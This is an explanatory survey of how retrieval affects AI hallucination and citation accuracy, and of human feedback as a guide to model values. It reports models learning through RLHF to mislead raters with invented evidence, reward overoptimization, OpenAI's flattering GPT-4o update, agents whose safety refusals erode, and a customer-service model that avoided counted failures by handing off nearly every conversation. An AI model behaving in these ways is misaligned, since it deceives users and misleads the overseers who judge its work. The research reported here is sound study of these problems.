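Search greatly improves AI models' answers to short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know from memory, using 1,000 questions selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA test and corrected. The best model at the time scored 55.6 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored lower. With web search, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode correctly answered 95.1% of the original SimpleQA questions.

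Such comparisons mix different sets of questions. Google's FACTS tests have the same problem. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the memory test and 73.2% on the search test, but the two tests use different questions.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without search, using the same opening questions. Each conversation had three turns and covered law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming. For the first three subjects, models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An AI judge then retrieved the sources, including full PDFs, and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. The judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether sources supported claims. For programming, the judge checked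 whether the code used packages and functions that exist.

Search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 54% to 38%. The benefit varied by subject, and on legal questions GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Newer models have since replaced both.

On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still failed to support 52% of the model's claims, down from 74%. For Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell further, from 84% to 30%. Finding a real paper is evidently easier than reporting its content correctly, partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found.

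An election study gives a rougher comparison under everyday conditions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on questions about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. Of the answers to ordinary voters' questions, 71% in English and 55% in Spanish were accurate and complete. Among answers without a citation, where the model had probably not searched, only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten. The models determined when to search, so the uncited answers may also have come from weaker models or harder questions.

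### Whether citations support the claims

Legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinate, although some providers advertised that retrieval eliminated hallucinations or guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested these claims in a preregistered study. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without such tools.

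Later studies distinguish several ways a citation can fail. First, the link may not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

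When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, raising the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suggest that a model confuses its sources when it has to combine many of them. Their method may exaggerate the problem, since it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, and the model may have meant it to support only the last one.

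Two studies of Google's AI Overviews reached very different figures. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran at the request of the New York Times, using questions from SimpleQA. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the text they cited. A third of all individual claims lacked support. On 158 questions that Oumi ran both before and after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

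A team at Washington University in St. Louis found fewer unsupported claims than Oumi did. They ran 55,393 searches on trending topics and checked 98,020 claims from the resulting overviews. About 11% of the claims lacked support in the cited pages or contradicted them (WashU, 2026). The difference may come from the questions, since SimpleQA's are deliberately hard. It may also come from the evidence, since Oumi compared claims with the passages that Google's links highlighted, while the Washington University team compared them with the content of the pages. Google objects that SimpleQA doesn't represent real searches and contains errors.

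A claim that its source doesn't support can still be true, as many of Oumi's must have been. The model may have known the answer from memory and attached a plausible link afterwards. The user then gets the right answer, but the link is no evidence for it, and a wrong answer could come with an equally plausible link. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found that answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

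### When the search finds the wrong document

The search is the first step that can go wrong. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on claims for which people had marked the Wikipedia articles that settle them. The top result came from a marked article for 71% of the claims, and at least one of the top ten results did for 90%.

When an AI system searches the open web, it may retrieve a more popular page instead of a better one. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

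The wording of a question also affects the answer. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits and only 4 explained the signature check. The broader questions may have led to general pages that leave it out.

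### When memory and documents disagree

Even with the right document in its prompt, a model may answer from memory. In the formula, this means that p(y|x,z) stays close to the probability the model would give y without z. This may have happened in some tests of DataGemma. Among the answers that contained no figures from Data Commons, 8% to 11% lacked them because the model had not used the tables in its prompt.

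A model is sometimes right to rely on its memory over a document. Suppose a document is ten times as likely to give 1934 if the bridge opened then as if it opened in 1932. Considering only those two years, the bridge model starts with odds of 35 to 40 for 1934, and the document multiplies them by ten, which gives a probability of about 90%. But if the model had started with 99% on 1932, perhaps because thousands of independent pages gave that year, the same document should raise 1934 only to about 9%. The model should therefore weigh documents against its memory, since it would accept every misprint if it always deferred to them and would gain nothing from the search if it never did.

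The right balance between memory and retrieved text depends on how reliable the memory is, and the model's confidence is an imperfect guide to this. Memory can help when the search fails. On one set of questions, the system by Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when none of its retrieved passages contained the answer. But for recent events, memory is almost certain to be out of date. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports on a Full Fact test that put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. An old memory or an old web page could equally explain the error.

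A model can also read correct sources and combine them wrongly. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini once took the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August.

### Wrong and outdated sources

Even when a model finds the right kind of page and reports it faithfully, the page may be wrong. Checking whether citations support claims can't reveal the error, because the claim and the page agree.

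Laws that have changed provide many examples. Arizona ordinarily gives voters five business days after a federal election to resolve a mismatch between the signature on their mail ballot and the one on file, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old deadline. Because nearly all the models made the same mistake, the researchers blame a lack of easily found current information. A majority vote among these models would have chosen the wrong deadline.

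Official sources didn't prevent such errors, since even an authoritative page can be five years old. Government sites made up 60% of citations in answers to ordinary questions, but how often a model cited them had no clear relation to its accuracy. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, took 95% and 38% of their citations from government sites.

### Sources that an AI wrote

A search may also find text that a model wrote. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contain AI text, as do 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites. The average AI Overview in the Washington University study cited about eight sources. If a search picked eight pages at random, the chance that at least one contained AI text would be 89% at the 24% rate and 63% at the 11.6% rate. Real searches don't pick pages at random, so these figures only show how hard it would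 be to avoid AI text by luck.

AI text can be true. A model that writes a page about a bridge from the city's record can include everything the record contains about the opening date. If it writes from memory instead, the page contains no more information about the bridge than the model did, by the data-processing inequality. A reader usually can't tell which source the model used.

The second case leads to circular sourcing. Once the tourist office has posted the bridge model's "1932", the next user's search can find the page, and the model repeats 1932 with a citation. Other sites copy the date. The error can return as soon as a search engine lists the page, without the training of a new model that model collapse requires.

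Copies make matters worse because the formula counts each as a separate document. Suppose three more sites copy the tourist office's page and match the question equally well. The four pages together get 63% of the weight, and the probability of 1934 drops from 56% to 32%. If the program keeps only the top few pages, enough copies that rank above the city's record could push it off the list.

This circle also occurs on a smaller scale within single conversations, where the model's earlier answers stay in the prompt. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

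AI also makes it easier to produce misleading material in bulk. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site publishes more articles now that its operators use generative AI. So far this has not overwhelmed the chatbots. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked 30 false stories from China, Iran and Russia when NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about them. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes how people also plant false pages for chatbots to repeat.

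### Provenance, snapshots and independent sources

A provenance record states where information came from, when, and who handled it. DataGemma attaches the database name and year to each figure it retrieves, so a user can see that a number is from 2021. In the bridge case, a search program could use a record reading "tourist office, from a chatbot's answer" to avoid treating the page as evidence. Such records help only if publishers keep them honestly, and even an accurate record doesn't show that a claim is true.

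Dated snapshots protect a collection against later contamination. The copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 is older than ChatGPT, so it contains hardly any text from modern language models, and nobody can alter its information about the bridge. It may contain older human errors, and it doesn't record who took office in 2019. A developer could use a snapshot for settled history and live official pages for things that change. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, wants models to check live, authoritative sources for time-sensitive facts. That works only if officials maintain the pages. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for stale pages, old PDFs and material from past elections still online.

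Independent sources are the best protection against copying, because extra copies of one source add no evidence. A retrieval program can group pages that share an origin and count each group once. If it counts the tourist office's page and its three copies as one source, the probability of 1934 returns to 56%.

Grouping alone doesn't capture the full value of agreement. The retrieval formula is a weighted average, so the combined probability can't exceed the highest probability from any single document. Two archives that each support 1934 at 84% still give 84% together, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's formula gave 98% for two independent newspapers. To reach that figure, the program or the model has to identify the sources as independent and count their agreement as further evidence. Identifying them as independent requires information about where each source got the date, for instance that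 one archivist used the builder's contract and another used a photograph of the opening ceremony.

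## Human feedback as the reference for values

Human feedback is the usual outside source for a model's values, because how a model should behave depends on what people want. Two independent archives can settle when a bridge opened, but not whether a model that is unsure of the date should admit it. To find that out, developers ask people or watch what they choose. Human feedback is less reliable than a proof checker, because people make mistakes and pick up opinions from the models they judge.

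### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Suppose users consistently rate "1934" higher than "probably 1934". They may like confidence itself, or they may care only about accuracy and mistake confidence for a sign of it. The ratings are the same either way, but a developer should train the model differently in each case.

More observation can't resolve this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. A pair (p, R) fits the observations if

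p(R) = π.

The proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the policy π, so every reward function fits every behaviour. So even an observer who could predict a person perfectly would not know what the person wanted.

It might seem that the simplest explanation should be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Every pair that fits must produce π, so none can be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because a short program can construct them from π:

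- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, for its own sake, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

A realistic account, in which users want accuracy but have particular biases, is longer because it has to include a description of the biases. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an account of almost the same length in which users have the opposite values. The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest, but they would already have to know which account is right.

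Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are behaviour too, and a developer has to assume that the answers are sincere and well informed. Yet people often agree about which of someone's choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. A machine may still be able to learn human values, but only if someone builds in such assumptions.

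### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference training assumes that people tend to choose the answer they value more, with random errors. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952, relates these choices to a score r for each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, people choose each half the time. If A scores one point more, they choose it 73% of the time. A reward model is a neural network that computes the score r from the question and the answer. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

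If people prefer the confident answer about the bridge in 70% of comparisons, the difference in score is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This number doesn't show whether people chose the other answer in the remaining 30% out of carelessness or because they want the model to admit doubt.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model, as in training on majority votes. The best model under this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the confident answer over the doubtful one by exp(0.85/β). If the starting model gives both equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives the confident answer 70% of the time, as often as people chose it. If β is 0.1, it admits doubt about once in 4,800 answers. A weak penalty can therefore make the model give the answer most people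 prefer almost every time.

Nobody rates answers during this stage. The reward model is fixed, and it reflects what certain people preferred, at one time, among the answers they saw. It serves as an anchor because its scores don't depend on the language model's current state. But the scores also don't change when people change their minds. For kinds of answer that no rater saw, the scores are extrapolations.

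### Optimising against a snapshot

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this weakness in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the original one.

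The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the original. The true score closely followed

d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

d (α − β d) for best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. Under reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has disappeared by 2.7 times that distance. Under best-of-n sampling, the gain disappears at twice the peak distance. They chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

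One cause is noise. Some answers get high scores by luck, so choosing the highest-scoring answers partly selects for luck. In the simplest model, this slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores even where the extra length no longer helps.

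Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. The penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true score at any given distance from that model, though this may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the truth. Neither set of experiments measured how far the raters' choices differ from what people really want.

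### When raters approve wrong answers

Raters' mistakes can do more harm once a model trains on them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters did not know whether they were judging a model's work from before or after RLHF.

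| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. After training, they defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that the raters wrote.

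In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

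They reran only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the tests with people. They also agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results from the tests with people still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained only on plausibility. Those results are weak evidence about ordinary preference training, in which the model and its judge usually have the relevant facts.

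### OpenAI's flattering update

A clearer case is the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

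The usual checks did not stop the release. The results of automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

This failure shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. OpenAI had to decide whether users who liked the update were getting what they wanted or making a mistake, and the ratings could not show which. An outdated snapshot was not the cause, since the users were real and their reactions recent. OpenAI also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

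### When people's opinions come from the model

Raters may also learn their opinions from the system they rate. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with a group of one AI and N − 1 people. All of them repeatedly measure the same unknown quantity, with random errors. The people report their estimates to the AI, which combines them and reports back. The AI weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's stated confidence by λ₂.

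Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's estimate already includes their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. One unit of the AI's confidence adds λ₂ to each person's confidence. When the N − 1 people report back, it returns to the AI as

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ units.

If this is less than one, the echoes fade and everyone converges on the truth as new measurements come in. If it is more than one, the echoes grow exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. The errors in the first few measurements then outweigh everything that comes later, so people could measure a bridge forever and still settle on the wrong length. With 100 people, this happens if each weight is more than 0.1.

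The theorem shows that the group will not settle on exactly the right value, but the error may be small. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give less weight to each member of a large group, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence counteract the echo.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people with opinions on topics such as population decline. Another copy summarised the group's opinions and acted as an expert for the simulated people to consult. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the expert, and real people may respond differently.

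Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they tracked the same frequent users over time, all six measures of diversity showed a decline linked to new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

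Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. A new version might, for example, have led people to use the chatbot for different tasks. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed.

If the loop operates, it makes human feedback a weaker reference for values, because a rater who learned from the model to expect confident answers will reward the model for confidence. A developer could limit this by collecting some judgments from people who haven't used the model.

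### Value drift in agents that learn from their work

Agents that improve through their own work can lose safe behaviour even when nobody intends it. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They looked for it in agents that update their weights, store memories, write or download tools, or reorganise how they work.

Shao and colleagues tested several models from Absolute Zero, which learn by writing and solving programming puzzles, and all of them became less safe. In a separate 200-step run, they measured safety every ten steps and found a gradual decline. Running the code checked the models' answers to the puzzles, but not whether the models refused harmful requests.

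An agent's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent did not refuse but the attack still failed.

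Feedback from customers can cause similar problems. An agent whose memory shows that refunds led to good ratings may start to offer refunds that nobody asked for. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases with such memories. In more than 60% of them, leading models repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. One model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the figure measures how easily such memories mislead a model, not how often they arise in practice.

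*Agent Drift* (2026) attributes such changes to shared memory, which brings an agent's past behaviour back into its prompts. Checks made only during training would miss these changes. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes monitoring each cycle of self-improvement for changes in vocabulary, answer format and other features, and adding a term to the training loss to preserve safety rules. Monitoring can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

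### Written principles, fresh labels and human approval

One remedy is to write down what the model should do and have an AI judge score answers against the text. Anthropic trains its models towards a written constitution, and OpenAI considers its Model Spec when it designs rewards. A text stays the same until someone edits it, and its writers can spend months on a question that a rater answers in seconds. They can also write that the model should admit doubt, even if most raters prefer confidence.

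But principles need interpretation. "Be honest about uncertainty" doesn't settle whether a model that is 80% sure of a date should add a warning, so the judge's habits partly determine the values the model learns. A principle also has little effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it. For example, the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged flattery when OpenAI released its update that flattered users.

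Periodic fresh labels address the weakness of the snapshot. Suppose a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh human choices before each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds

β d log k

to the final true score, if α and β stay the same. At the distance where a single stage would peak, two stages instead of one raise the score by 69%. Each further doubling of k adds the same amount, so the gain per round of labelling shrinks. Fresh labels don't correct mistakes that raters make every time, and they may bring in opinions that people have picked up from the model. Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability. Labels may not always be necessary, since an assistant trained without human preference labels scored about as well on average as one trained with them,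 though people had still chosen the standard that it followed.

Human approval of each new version provides much less information, often just a yes or a no. But a person can object to something no test measures, as OpenAI's expert testers did. This helps only if the objection can stop a release even when test results are good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such grounds.

### A customer-service model with outside checks

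*CARE*, the October 2026 report on a customer-service model, describes a system that combines versions of all three remedies. The food-delivery company Keeta used the system to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model. The system's principles are the company's written policies, which staff can revise at any time. Its labels are corrections to the model's latest mistakes, but an external AI model writes them instead of people.

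The external model reviews each conversation without seeing its earlier quality labels or which model produced it. A second, independent review must confirm each failure. If the customer-service model was at fault, the external model finds the first decision that was wrong under the policy in force at the time and writes the smallest correction to it. The correction may use only what the customer-service model could have known then. For example, suppose the customer-service model told a customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food, when the records showed only that nobody had collected it. The correction removes that claim but can't add what the company learned later.

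A copy of the customer-service model then receives the diagnosis and the correction, and the original model, which receives neither, is trained to match the copy's probabilities. Each new version must at least match the previous version's combined score from simulated conversations, then go through a trial with real customers before a person approves it.

| | After initial training | After five rounds | GPT-5.4 |
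|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases with a confirmed failure | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Simulated cases completed correctly | 93.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4, in percentage points | −4.6 | +1.7 | – |

Confirmed failures fell from 36 to 11 across the test's 559 cases. The final difference in customer satisfaction was not statistically significant, so the new model roughly matched GPT-5.4.

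The combined score matters because a model can avoid failures by making few decisions. When the developers trained the model on the same corrections with a common method that learns directly from preferred and rejected answers, it began handing conversations to human staff in its first reply. It made so few decisions that its rate of confirmed failures was only 1.88%. A developer who looked only at failures would have chosen this version, even though it completed just 15.1% of cases correctly.

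These results don't show that the outside checks were necessary, because the developers did not test a version without them. The same inspection procedure finds failures for training and, on different cases, counts them in the final test, so a type of mistake that it overlooks would be neither corrected nor counted. The developers have not yet reported how well the procedure's verdicts agree with those of human annotators. They suggest that the model could eventually write its own corrections, but they would keep inspection and verification outside the model.
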